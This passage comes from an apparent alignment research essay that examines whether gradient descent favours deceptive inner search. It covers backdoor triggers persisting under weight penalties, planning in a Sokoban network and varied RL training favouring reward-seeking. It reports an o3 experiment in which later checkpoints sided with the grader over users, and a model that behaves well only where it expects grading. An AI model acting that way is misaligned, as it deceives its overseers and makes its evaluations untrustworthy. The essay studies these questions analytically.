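Arguments about the smallest or fastest model apply to real networks only if training favours such models. Ordinary training doesn't directly favour them, because it keeps a network's size fixed, and usually its computation per input too. There is therefore no advantage in leaving units idle, and using otherwise idle units to form a trigger takes no extra time.

Gradient descent changes the weights to improve the score, often with an added penalty on the sum of their squares. This penalty can favour a circuit with more gates over one with fewer. Suppose two units carry the same signal and the next layer needs twice that signal. Reading it from one unit with a weight of 2 adds 4 to the penalty, but reading it from both with weights of 1 adds only 2. The penalty therefore favours using both units, even though the smallest circuit would have only one.

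Training does seem to prefer simple solutions in another sense. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that an agent in a small grid world began with simple policies that scored badly and moved in sudden stages to complex ones that scored well. The paper measures complexity with the local learning coefficient, which is lower when the weights near a solution can vary more without worsening the score.

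Selecting for this kind of simplicity would not remove a trigger, though minimizing the number of gates would. If no training input comes close to setting off the trigger, small changes to its weights don't change the training score, so it adds nothing to the coefficient. But training also does not favor building a trigger that never affects the score.

The Sokoban network loses 0.1 points for each step, which makes it a small test of whether a time penalty discourages planning. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that the network often walks in circles at the start of a level, and that its plan changes 60 per cent faster while it does so. They concluded that it circles to gain time to plan, and that training encourages this. Finishing a level earns 10 points, enough to offset the penalty for 100 steps, so a few extra steps are worthwhile if they prevent a push that would make the level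 unsolvable. A stronger penalty might have stopped the circling, but it might also have produced a worse player.

One can also argue, much as Rohin Shah does about smallest circuits, that gradient descent shouldn't select for inner search, because a network with a fixed number of layers may do better by using its computation for good rules of thumb. This challenges Hubinger's premise about search but not his step from many tasks to one. That step would work equally well if we measured networks by their squared weights instead of their gates, since the same networks pass both tests.

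The Sokoban network shows that the argument doesn't hold for every task, though it is plausible for many. That network reuses the same weights at every step and extends many paths at once, so its planning takes much less computation than testing whole plans one by one. Training may therefore favour specialized forms of search that need little computation, even where it wouldn't favour a general one. Such a planner would be much less likely than a general learner to produce new policies with goals of their own.

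### Varied training

Hubinger's argument applies only when there are enough tasks to make a general learner smaller than a set of stored policies. Variety may matter for a related reason in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organizations, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during such training. It predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as working out what will earn reward and doing that.

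A rare general strategy can overtake common specialized habits if the training is varied enough. Suppose training consists of a million episodes, spread evenly over some number of environments. A habit that works in only one environment can earn reward in 100,000 episodes if there are ten environments, but in only 1,000 episodes if there are 1,000 environments. A strategy that works everywhere can earn reward in all million episodes in both cases. *Physics of RL* finds this pattern in a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diversity it needs to dominate. The boundary above which it dominates is close to a straight line when initial rarity and diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

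The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and found that later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* using Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the original result.

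These results support only the first part of the many-task assumption, that variety favours a general procedure over a collection of special ones. Hubinger's argument for this compares the sizes of circuits, while the framework's describes how often training reinforces a trait, and a strategy could spread without being the smallest. A general strategy also doesn't have to involve search. A model might predict what the grader would like from what it learned in training, without comparing policies.

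Reward-seeking is still relevant to deception, because a model that seeks reward behaves well wherever it expects to be graded and might behave differently elsewhere. But that difference would come from a goal the model learned directly, while Hubinger's example requires a model that searches for a policy and happens to find a deceptive one. Nobody has yet shown that varied training produces such a model.
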